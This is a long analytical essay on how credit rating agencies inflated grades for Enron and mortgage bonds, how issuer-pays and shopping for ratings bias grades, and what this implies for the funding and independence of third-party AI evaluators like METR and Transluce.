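Senator Joseph Lieberman described Enron's final weeks in his statement for the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rating the Raters*. As Enron's shares fell that autumn, an S&P analyst expressed "a great deal of confidence" that there would be no more surprises. On 8 November, Enron disclosed that it had overstated its earnings by more than half a billion dollars since 1997, and its shares dropped to $8.41. The agencies still rated it investment grade. When Moody's and S&P cut it to junk on 28 November, the shares were trading at just over a dollar.

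Fitch's president, Stephen Joynt, told CNN (2002) that rating agencies do not pretend to be auditors and might not have acted much differently without better information. That is a fair defence of Enron's ratings up to the autumn of 2001, but a poor one for the last three weeks, when the company had already admitted the false earnings and any investor could see the share price.

The agencies had a better reason to hesitate in November. Enron's loan contracts contained ratings triggers, clauses that would force it to repay $3.9 billion if its rating fell below investment grade. Dynegy, a rival, had agreed to buy Enron, and an early downgrade could have bankrupted Enron before the purchase went through. An agency that published its doubts could therefore have caused the default it was warning about. But waiting protected Enron's lenders at the expense of people who bought its bonds in the meantime.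 An AI evaluator would face a similar choice if a bad grade automatically shut a developer out of its main market.

After the collapse, the agencies asked other companies for more information about off-balance-sheet entities and ratings triggers. Asking could help with companies that answer truthfully, but it does little about a company willing to lie unless the agency can check the answers against evidence the company does not control.

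### When a grade becomes a permit

Enron's triggers were in private contracts, but governments have also based rules on ratings. American regulators have used them since the 1930s to restrict which bonds banks may own. From 1975, the SEC let brokers hold less capital against bonds with high grades from agencies it recognised. Many fund managers were also barred from buying anything below investment grade. A company whose rating rose from BB+ to BBB- could therefore sell its bonds to many more buyers, even if nobody had learned anything new about its finances.

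The law professor Frank Partnoy called this a "regulatory license". He argued that companies pay agencies largely for the legal privileges that come with a grade, so an agency can keep its customers even when its grades contain little information. This would help explain why the big agencies survived Enron and, later, the far more costly failure of their mortgage-bond ratings.

To test the idea, researchers need to separate a grade's legal effect from the information in it. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) studies a case where only the legal effect changed. In February 2003, the SEC certified a fourth rating agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), so that its ratings counted under rules on bond investment. If investors used ratings only as information, the certification should have mattered little, because they learned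 nothing new from it about the companies DBRS had rated.

Even so, bond yields, the returns investors demand, moved in the direction of the DBRS ratings. A company's borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points for each notch by which DBRS rated it higher than other agencies did. That would save almost $2 million a year on the manufacturer's $500 million bond.

Two patterns fit Partnoy's explanation better than the possibility that investors simply trusted DBRS more once the SEC had approved it. The effect came mainly from cases where DBRS gave the better grade, whereas greater trust should have made its unfavourable ratings matter too. The effect was also larger near the investment-grade boundary, where one more good rating was most likely to change what investors could legally buy.

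Ratings can also affect companies whose own finances have not changed. Agencies have often been reluctant to rate a company above its government, so a cut to the government's rating can lower the ratings of the strongest companies in the country. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* finds that after such cuts, companies limited by this ceiling saw their bond yields rise more and reduced investment more than other companies did. The study shows that a rating can harm a company for reasons outside its control, though it does not separate the effect of regulation from other reasons investors care about ratings.

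Dodd-Frank also required the SEC to replace credit ratings in its regulations with other standards of creditworthiness. The SEC was still doing this more than a decade later, when it adopted *Removal of References to Credit Ratings From Regulation M* (2023).

American insurers can still use ratings to determine how much capital they must hold, and some of those ratings come in private letters that only the borrower and its investors see. The public therefore can't compare these grades with later defaults. A news article reproduced in a public response to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, describes a study of these letters by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the American insurance regulators' association. Insurers held about $350 billion of private loans with such ratings at the end of 2023. Smaller agencies' confidential grades were notably higher, on average,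 than the association's own assessments.

One of those smaller agencies, KBRA (formerly Kroll), called the research "statistically unsound". Its *Private and Public Ratings* (2026) reports almost identical stability scores for the agency's private and public ratings, 96.1% and 96%. But stability measures how much an agency changes its grades, and a grade that was too high from the start can stay the same until the borrower defaults.

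## Why did the ratings of mortgage bonds fail?

In 2006 Moody's gave its highest grade, triple-A, to $869 billion of mortgage bonds, and later downgraded 83% of them. Phil Angelides, who chaired the federal commission on the financial crisis, gave these figures at a 2010 hearing covered in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. The agencies' grades for companies had a good record, so something about mortgages, or about the business of rating them, must have been different. There is evidence that the agencies used bad models, and also that they distorted their models to please the banks that paid them. But there is also evidence that many of the downgraded bonds cost their owners little money, which makes it harder to say how wrong the grades were.

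### How risky loans became triple-A bonds

A bank that has lent to thousands of home buyers can sell the loans to a company set up to buy them. The company raises the money by issuing bonds, called residential mortgage-backed securities, and pays the bondholders from the borrowers' monthly payments. It divides the bonds into ranked classes called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after losses have wiped out every tranche below it, so the senior tranche is less risky than an equal share in all the loans would be.

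*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates this with three loans that each owe $1 and have a 10% chance of paying nothing. The loans back three tranches that each promise $1. The junior tranche fails if any loan defaults, the middle one if at least two default, and the senior one only if all three do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

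But the loans may all depend on the same housing market. Suppose that house prices fall one time in ten. Each loan then has a 55% chance of default, compared with 5% at other times, so its overall chance is still 10%. These are the chances that each tranche fails:

| Tranche | Independent defaults | Shared housing market | All default together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 27.1% | 21.9% | 10% |
| Middle | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
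| Senior | 0.1% | 1.7% | 10% |

Each column adds up to 30%, because the loans are equally risky in all three. Correlation only moves risk from the junior tranche to the senior one. An analyst could therefore grade every loan correctly and still underestimate the risk of the senior tranche by a factor of 17.

Data from good years would make the mistake worse. An analyst who had seen only rising house prices would put each loan's chance of default at 5% and the senior tranche's at one in 8,000. The tranche's true chance of default in the example is about one in 60. The agencies were in a similar position because lending to subprime borrowers (those with poor credit records) had been rare until recently. According to Coval and colleagues, it grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. The agencies also had little practice with correlation because they had always rated companies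 one at a time.

AI developers rely on the same arithmetic when they protect a model with several safeguards. If each of three safeguards misses one attack in ten, and they fail independently, one attack in a thousand should get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten will. An evaluator who tests each safeguard separately cannot tell which figure is closer to the real rate.

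Banks also repeated the process by buying the middling tranches of many mortgage deals, pooling them, and issuing new tranches against the pool. Most of these new tranches again received triple-A grades. Bonds backed by a pool of other debts are called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and a CDO made from the tranches of earlier deals is called a CDO-squared. According to Moody's figures cited by Coval and colleagues, the share of CDOs backed by other structured products rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

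### The scale of the failure

From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave a triple-A grade to 42,625 mortgage securities, according to Angelides. In 2006 it did so more than 30 times every working day. At the time of the hearing, only four American corporations had that grade. Worldwide, about 60% of structured products were triple-A, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs from 2000 to 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report.

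The agencies downgraded many mortgage securities soon after rating them. In July 2007, Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime mortgage securities within a few days. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). Merrill Lynch arranged 30 triple-A tranches of CDOs backed by consumer debts in 2007, and 27 of them fell to junk.

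In its 2011 final report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". It argued that banks could not have sold the securities without the agencies' approval, and that some investors had to rely on ratings because rules allowed them to buy only securities with high enough grades. The commission blamed flawed computer models, pressure from the banks, the pursuit of market share and a lack of staff. This list is probably accurate, but it does not show how much each cause mattered.

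### How far model error can explain it

Coval and colleagues tested whether honest mistakes would have been enough to make the ratings fail. They simulated 40 CDOs, each backed by 100 bonds with a 5% chance of default over five years. Investors recovered half their money when a bond defaulted. The simulation used a simplified version of the industry's standard method, which draws a random number for each bond and counts the bond as defaulted if the number falls below a cut-off. The random numbers for bonds backing the same CDO had a correlation of 0.2, so those bonds tended to default together.

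The individual bonds would have been rated just below investment grade. In each CDO, the junior tranche absorbed the first 6% of losses and the middle tranche the next 6%. This protected the senior tranche, which held 88% of the money, enough for it to be rated AAA. A CDO-squared then pooled the 40 middle tranches, each rated at the lowest investment grade. All of its tranches except the junior one were also rated AAA.

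They then changed the assumptions to see what would happen to the AAA tranches if the original estimates had been slightly wrong:

| True conditions | Senior tranche of an ordinary CDO | Middle tranche of the CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | AAA | AAA |
| Default chance 7.5% instead of 5% | AAA | BBB range |
| Default chance 10% instead of 5% | A range | Below the lowest grade |
| Correlation 0.4 instead of 0.2 | A range | B range |

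An error of 2.5 percentage points would have left the underlying bonds in the BB range, but it dropped the CDO-squared's middle tranche from AAA almost to junk. The simulation also assumed that defaults in one pool were independent of defaults in another. In reality, different pools often held mortgages from the same regions and years, so real securities may have been more fragile than the simulated ones.

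The researchers chose their numbers to resemble typical deals, not to reproduce any actual market. The simulation therefore shows that innocent errors could have produced mass downgrades of CDOs, but it doesn't show that the agencies' errors were innocent. It also shows that the agencies needed to be extremely sure of their estimates to justify the grades. Investors could not see from a letter grade that a slightly different assumption would have changed it by several categories.

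Coval and colleagues also identify a problem that accurate estimates would not have fixed. A rating reflects how likely a bond is to lose money, but not the economic conditions in which it would do so. Suppose that two bonds each have a 1% chance of failing, one if a hurricane strikes Florida and the other only in a deep recession. They could have the same rating, but the second would fail when its owner's other investments were also losing value. Senior tranches resemble the second bond, because pooling mortgages evens out the bad luck of individual borrowers and leaves mainly the risk of a general slump. The agencies rated tranches on the same letter scale as company bonds, which encouraged investors to treat the two as interchangeable.

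Raymond McDaniel, Moody's chief executive, defended the company's ratings as reasonable when it issued them. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, he said that the 2006 loans at first performed much like similar loans during the recession of 2000 and 2001, and that the triple-A bonds had enough protection to withstand that. He said that only data from the second quarter of 2007 made it clear that the loans might do worse. Warren Buffett, whose investment firm was Moody's largest shareholder, told the commission that the whole American public had believed house prices could not fall dramatically.

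House prices had kept rising through the earlier recession, so that recession was a poor test of what would happen when they fell. Few people foresaw the crash, but defending the agencies on that basis also assumes that they gave the grades their own models supported.

### Grades that went beyond the model

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, checked that assumption with data on 916 CDOs rated by one of the three big agencies. For each CDO, they compared the share that could be AAA under the agency's main model with the share that the agency rated AAA.

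The model was fairly standard. In a 2009 version of the paper, Griffin and Tang report a correlation of 0.82 between its results and those of a simple simulation they built. But the correlation between the model's results and the agency's final decisions was only 0.49. The agency raised the AAA share in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment across the whole sample was an increase of 12.1 percentage points.

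The agency made the largest adjustments to the CDOs that looked worst. In the fifth of the sample with the lowest scores, 42.6% of the money qualified as AAA under the model, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4%. On a $500 million CDO, that difference would increase the AAA bonds from $213 million to $347 million. In the fifth with the highest scores, the average adjustment was close to zero.

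Analysts may make an adjustment in good faith because they know something that the model leaves out, such as the skill of the CDO's manager or an insurance policy against losses. Griffin and Tang checked for both, along with other protections, and found that they did not explain the pattern. If analysts had been adding useful information, CDOs with large adjustments should have done at least as well as their grades implied, but the agency later downgraded them more severely. The study covers only one agency and cannot show what the analysts were thinking, but it is strong evidence that their judgement made the grades worse.

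Griffin and Tang also found that the agency did not apply its own default standard for AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. Together, the looser standard and the adjustments left the AAA tranches with, on average, only as much protection as a BBB rating required. In the 2009 version of their paper, they estimated from the difference in yield between AAA and BBB bonds that investors had overpaid by about $86 billion for the 916 CDOs.

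The lower standard added about 2.7 percentage points to the size of the AAA tranches, much less than the adjustments did. It matters more as evidence about trust, because investors who read the agency's published criteria carefully could still have misunderstood the grade. In April 2007 the agency began applying the published standard to most new CDOs, but it kept using the looser one to review older deals.

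Most CDOs also had a similar structure, according to Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz's study of 3,912 tranches. Most of the tranches were rated AAA, although the loans behind them had an average rating of only B+. One reason is that agencies gave banks free access to their rating software. A bank could adjust the mix of loans and the size of each tranche until the deal only just qualified for the ratings the bank wanted. This is a practical version of the biased rule in economic theory, which passes as many products as possible while keeping buyers just willing to accept them.

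An AI evaluator faces a similar problem if it gives developers its exact tests in advance. Readers of a CDO rating also had no way of knowing that a figure of 42.6% had been changed to 69.4%. This suggests that an evaluator that departs from its own scoring method should publish the original score next to the adjusted one and explain the change.

### Pressure from the banks

People who worked at Moody's have tried to explain why the ratings were so generous. According to HuffPost, Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the unit that rated subprime CDOs, told the commission that managers had to justify every deal they lost. He managed to refuse only one especially doubtful CDO, and the bank took it to another agency and got the two triple-A grades it wanted. In 2000, by contrast, his managers had praised him for turning down a deal backed by telecommunications loans, many of which soon defaulted.

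Mark Froeba, a former senior vice president at Moody's, said that banks could ask the agency to keep particular analysts off their deals, or to assign all their deals to a more "flexible" one. He also said that Moody's ratings remained accurate for products on which it faced no competition. If so, the agency still had the skill to rate accurately, and its ratings were least reliable where clients could most easily switch to a competitor.

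The agencies were also short of staff, although they could afford to hire more. Their combined revenues rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, said that the CDO team was "always under-resourced" despite wide profit margins. Kolchinsky's manager told him that he spent too much time reading research. Understaffing can have the same effect as pressure, because an overworked analyst has less time to find reasons to object.

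These witnesses spoke after the crash, when they had reason to distance themselves from it, so the internal messages that Senate investigators obtained are better evidence of what people knew at the time. In a June 2005 email, a mortgage broker warned the head of S&P's mortgage-bond group of "seeds of destruction" in the financial markets. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded from this and other emails that senior managers and analysts at both agencies knew that the mortgage market was getting worse and credit risk was rising. But they could have known this without knowing that any particular grade was wrong.

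In the most famous message, an analyst complained that a model missed half of a deal's risk, but said that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". This message is easy to overinterpret. Griffin and Tang point out that the SEC examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, and S&P's president told Congress there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. The pattern across hundreds of CDOs is harder to dismiss than any email because it doesn't depend on whether someone wrote down a motive.

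*Rating Shopping or Catering?* tests two ways in which competition could have inflated the grades. Banks could have shopped for the most lenient agency, or agencies could have relaxed their grades to please the banks. Tranches with AAA grades from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches with only one, although they should have been safer if shopping were the explanation. The agencies also disagreed about correlations and sometimes even about the quality of the loans, yet they usually gave AAA grades to tranches of exactly the same size. An agency tended to adjust its result upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This fits catering better than it fits banks choosing between independent opinions. A second evaluator is therefore a weak safeguard if it knows what the first will accept and both want the developer's business.

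Model error and pressure probably reinforced each other. The adjustments that Griffin and Tang documented were large overall, but the agency hardly adjusted the CDOs with the best scores and still rated more than 85% of the money in them AAA. The model could therefore produce huge AAA tranches on its own. It also did little to protect analysts from pressure, because small changes to assumptions that nobody could check had a large effect on the result.

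### Downgrades and losses

A downgrade is a change in an agency's opinion, so a downgraded bond can still make every payment. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, doubling the chance of default from 5% to 10% lowered the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO from AAA to the A range but reduced its expected payments by only 0.01%. The same change halved the expected payments of the CDO-squared's middle tranche.

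In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig tracked payments through the end of 2013 on almost all the American mortgage securities issued up to 2008 without a government-backed guarantee. Bonds originally rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3% of their principal. AAA bonds backed by subprime loans did especially well, probably because their issuers had put thicker layers of junior tranches beneath them. Ospina and Uhlig concluded that the agencies had misrated AAA mortgage bonds only modestly, and that the usual account of ratings and the crisis needs revising.

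Their finding is strong evidence against treating the 83% downgrade rate as a measure of losses. But a 2.3% loss is still high for a grade that is supposed to mean almost no risk. In S&P's long-run records, only 0.67% of AAA companies defaulted within ten years, so even an investor who recovered nothing from those defaults would have lost less than 1%. If investors typically recover half their money after a default, a 2.3% loss is closer to what they would expect from companies rated between BBB and BB. The comparison is a little unfair, because the mortgage bonds' record covers one terrible period, while the corporate figures average good and bad decades.

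The average also doesn't show that a few securities accounted for most of the losses, and the study does not cover CDOs, where the grades failed most badly. Benmelech and Dlugosz counted $93.4 billion of write-downs at Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch by October 2008 from CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debts. Write-downs are accounting estimates rather than missed payments, but they can cause a bank to fail. An index of lower-rated (BBB) subprime mortgage bonds from early 2007 also fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

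Bondholders could also lose money on a bond that eventually paid in full. Many had to sell when a bond lost its investment grade, at a time when few others were buying. The Senate investigators found that the mass downgrades triggered these sales and damaged financial firms worldwide. The agencies therefore caused harm both by giving the high grades and by withdrawing so many at once. An AI evaluator whose grades determined who could buy or insure a model could cause a similar shock by correcting a long-standing mistake in a single week.

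### Settlements and reforms

S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the US Department of Justice, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit to breaking the law, but it acknowledged in a signed statement of facts that it had based decisions about testing and introducing updates to its CDO model partly on how they would affect its business with issuers. It had told investors throughout that its ratings were independent and objective.

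Moody's settled in January 2017 for almost $864 million, also without admitting liability. It acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard than its published one for some triple-A securities, and had not told the general market. Griffin and Tang had found a similar gap between published and actual standards. Moody's also agreed to keep its commercial staff separate from its analysts, and to have its chief executive certify compliance for several years.

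The settlements usefully disclosed facts that investors could not have discovered from the grades, but they were less effective as a deterrent. Moody's had revenue of about $2.2 billion in 2007, and its settlement payment was less than five months' worth. The payment came a decade later, largely at the expense of those who held the company's shares in 2017. Managers who had received shares and options during the boom could have sold them long before.

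The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further on paper. It created an SEC office to examine the agencies every year, and later SEC rules barred sales staff from taking part in ratings. The ban blocks one route for commercial pressure, but a manager who wants market share can still hire, promote and fire analysts with that goal in mind. The Act also required issuers of many asset-backed securities to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, though regulators exempted deals made up entirely of the safest kinds of mortgage. Keeping some of the risk gives a bank a reason to care about the quality of its loans, but it doesn't make the rating agencies stricter.

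Greater legal liability could have changed the agencies' incentives more directly. Congress repealed a rule that had shielded them from being sued as experts when an issuer quoted their ratings in its offering documents. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote the ratings. Because SEC rules required the ratings to appear in the documents for some asset-backed bonds, issuers could not sell those bonds to the public. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce the requirement, which largely removed this particular threat of liability. The agencies could refuse because the market could not function without them, and a law on AI evaluators could run into the same problem if only two or three evaluators were qualified.

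After the reforms, banks still paid for their own ratings. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Dodd-Frank had done little about this conflict of interest, and that the Senate panel wanted the SEC to rank agencies by how accurate their ratings were. A ranking would have rewarded agencies for accurate ratings, even ones their clients disliked. The SEC instead required agencies to publish standard tables showing how often borrowers with each grade defaulted or changed grade. Investors can use these tables to compare agencies, but only for grades the agencies disclose.

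### Private-letter ratings

Insurance regulators can see the private-letter ratings that insurers use to set their capital, but the public cannot. An insurer may want a generous rating as much as the borrower does, since it can then hold less capital against the loan. This removes a safeguard that mortgage bonds had, at least in principle, because their buyers wanted accurate ratings unless they only needed a rating that allowed them to buy.

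The National Association of Insurance Commissioners found that smaller agencies' private grades were notably higher than its own analysts' assessments, but its comparison might exaggerate the average difference. If insurers tend to seek a private letter after the association's analysts have given a loan a low grade, the loans with both grades will include many on which the two sides disagree. But insurers that do this are shopping for a rating, which is itself a problem. The comparison also cannot rule out that the association's analysts are too strict.

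In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that insurers' growing reliance on smaller rating agencies could inflate assessments of creditworthiness. KBRA reported that its private grades were stable, which is only limited reassurance because many AAA mortgage bonds also had stable grades until the summer of 2007.

Since January 2026, the association's analysts have been able to challenge an agency's grade if their own assessment differs by three or more notches. This gives agencies a reason to avoid extremely generous grades, even if the analysts seldom use the power. But smaller differences can still matter a great deal. If the analysts think a loan deserves BB+ and an agency rates it BBB in a private letter, the loan counts as investment grade, and the analysts can't challenge the rating because the gap is only two notches.

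The regulators could also publish how many loans each agency had placed in each grade and how many of those had since defaulted. Outsiders could then test the private grades without learning who the borrowers were.

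## Does it matter who pays and picks the evaluator?

We can't tell from the mortgage ratings how much payment distorts a grade, because weak models and pressure from banks pushed the grades in the same direction. A better test would change who pays and picks the evaluators but keep the evaluators the same. Economists ran such a test in the Indian state of Gujarat, with auditors who measure factory pollution.

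### A trial with 473 factories

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to file a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, sampled the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new audit rules for two years, while the rest kept the old ones.

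Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace that auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the original readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

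To check how honest the old system was, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants still under it, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which was less likely to attract attention than a spotless result. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors probably didn't take all their measurements.

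Under the new rules, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd on a bell curve. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

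In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired it directly. This is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives caused the false reports, and that replacing dishonest firms with honest ones would not have been enough.

The trial can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. The parts also depend on one another. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. Repeat measurements would be less effective if a reputation for leniency still won auditors their next contract, and a randomly assigned auditor can't do honest work for a fee below the cost of that work. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its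 own, but that evidence did not come from the randomisation. The trial therefore supports changing payment, selection and checking together, and gives much weaker support for an AI evaluator that merely declines the developer's money.

### When rating agencies changed who paid

The history of credit ratings offers a rough substitute for a randomised experiment. In 1970 Moody's began charging companies to grade the bonds they issued, an arrangement called issuer-pays. S&P kept charging investors until 1974, so for four years the two agencies graded the same bonds for different customers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's grades as a benchmark to measure how S&P's grades changed when it adopted issuer-pays. S&P's grades had been lower than Moody's, but they rose after the switch and the difference disappeared.

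S&P raised its grades only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern. But Jiang and colleagues measured the level of the grades, so they could not tell whether S&P had been too strict before or became too lenient afterwards. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. The gap between the two agencies' grades was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

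Competition can make ratings better or worse, depending on who pays the competitor. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) examined the growth of Fitch, which, like Moody's and S&P, charges issuers. As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and their grades became worse at predicting default. Xia's *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (2014) found that S&P's grades for a company became more responsive to its credit risk after Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began to cover that company.

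Fitch could win clients from S&P by giving higher ratings. Egan-Jones was not competing for the issuers' fees, but its ratings could make S&P look slow or lenient. Egan-Jones may have chosen companies that investors were already worried about, in which case S&P might have watched them more closely anyway. Still, the two studies suggest that an AI developer's paid evaluators would be more careful if someone outside the developer's control were testing the same models.

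The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model, concluding that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government ratings would. One of its arguments is that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher grades defaulted less often over ten years. But agencies can rank bonds correctly and still grade them all too high, which would mislead an investor who relies on AAA to mean almost no risk.

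Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high grades and that agencies inflate them to win business, but argues that removing that incentive alone would not make ratings accurate. The Gujarat trial is consistent with this, since it gave auditors a reason to be accurate as well as removing a reason to lie.

Charging readers would not work well for AI summaries. Few people will pay for a verdict they can read for free, so an evaluator funded by subscriptions has to limit its verdicts to subscribers. That leaves developers, donors and governments to pay for public verdicts.

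### The best of several honest grades

A developer that picks its evaluator can get an inflated grade even if nobody is biased. Suppose evaluators' errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one point. Two independent grades of the same model will then differ by about 1.13 points on average. The higher grade is half that distance above their midpoint, and the midpoint is correct on average, so a developer that publishes only the higher grade gains about 0.56 points on average.

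| Grades sought | Average error of the best grade | Chance that the best grade is too high | Average error if half the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 88% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 97% | 0.82 |

The last column is for evaluators that use similar methods and so tend to make the same mistakes. A developer gains less by shopping among them because they disagree less, but their shared mistakes still affect the grade.

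Readers can correct for shopping if they know how many grades the developer sought. If the developer had to publish all of them, readers could also average them. The average of three independent grades has no upward bias, and its typical error is only 0.58 points. Using more evaluators therefore helps the public when all of them publish, but the developer benefits when it can choose which grades are published. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to use several evaluators and to encourage those evaluators to share how their conclusions differ.

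Changing how developers pay would be less effective. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required clients to pay upfront for ratings. An agency that gets its fee whatever rating it gives has less reason to inflate the rating, but the client can still withhold the result and avoid that agency next time.

### When reputation keeps a rater honest

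*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a comparison of issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings, relays the usual defence of paid raters, which is that no single fee is worth risking the investor trust their business depends on. Whether that is true depends on how likely a lenient grade is to be exposed. Suppose leniency would win an evaluator $2 million in extra work, and exposure would cost it $30 million in future business. Leniency then loses money on average if the chance of exposure is above about 7%. The expected loss from exposure is $6 million if the chance is 20%, but only $600,000 if it is 2%.

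Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet developed a fuller model in *Rating the raters* (2009), in which reputation restrains an agency only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and it always inflates its grades when its reputation is good enough. A long record of honest work is therefore less reassuring if an evaluator's business has recently changed.

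*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models a market in which some investors take ratings at face value. Agencies in the model inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures that would damage an agency's reputation are less likely. Competition among agencies can make the market less efficient because issuers have more ratings to shop among.

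Both models give reason to doubt paid evaluators of AI, because the industry is booming, many readers can't judge an evaluation, and a wrong verdict about catastrophic risk may go unnoticed for years. Reputation affects an evaluator funded by donations differently. Donors who want early warnings about AI may stop giving if the evaluator seems lenient toward developers, which could lead it to exaggerate a danger.

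### Donations and free computing

METR reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of employees of companies that build the most advanced models. Its money comes from foundations, pooled charitable funds and individuals, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, which means free use of their models. Tokens are the units of text for which developers charge customers.

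Some of METR's use of free tokens resembles a food inspector taking a sample without paying for it. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and charging the evaluator for those tokens would only use up its budget. But METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, and would otherwise have to buy them. A developer could therefore raise METR's costs by withdrawing the tokens, even though it has never paid METR. METR could reduce this dependence by using each developer's free tokens only to test that developer's models.

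Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* instead allows it to take money from developers and their staff, provided it publishes each year what share of its revenue came from them. In 2025, unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue, and those from the holdings of OpenAI employees made up 6%. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

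A donation from an employee gives the company less control than a contract would, because the company can't cancel it. But employees of a developer often hold its shares, so a damaging report could reduce both their wealth and their later gifts. In Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, the larger group of donors works for a competitor, so a reader could suspect bias for or against OpenAI. Readers can at least take the figures into account, which they couldn't do if Transluce had only called itself independent.

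### Jobs, friends and the next invitation

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the evaluators for looking at conflicts of interest too narrowly. He traces how the same people move between AI companies, the charities that fund AI safety work and the evaluators, and asks how readers would feel if oil companies had similar ties to the people who evaluate their pollution. Under METR's conflict policy, which he quotes, staff write down any potential conflicts in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is demanding as written, but METR's own staff decide what the outsider would think.

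Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. The standard's checklist includes a question about whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. METR could correctly answer "No" for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, even though one person on the assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed these talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. But a rule that lets people evaluate a company while they seek a job there misses an obvious conflict of interest.

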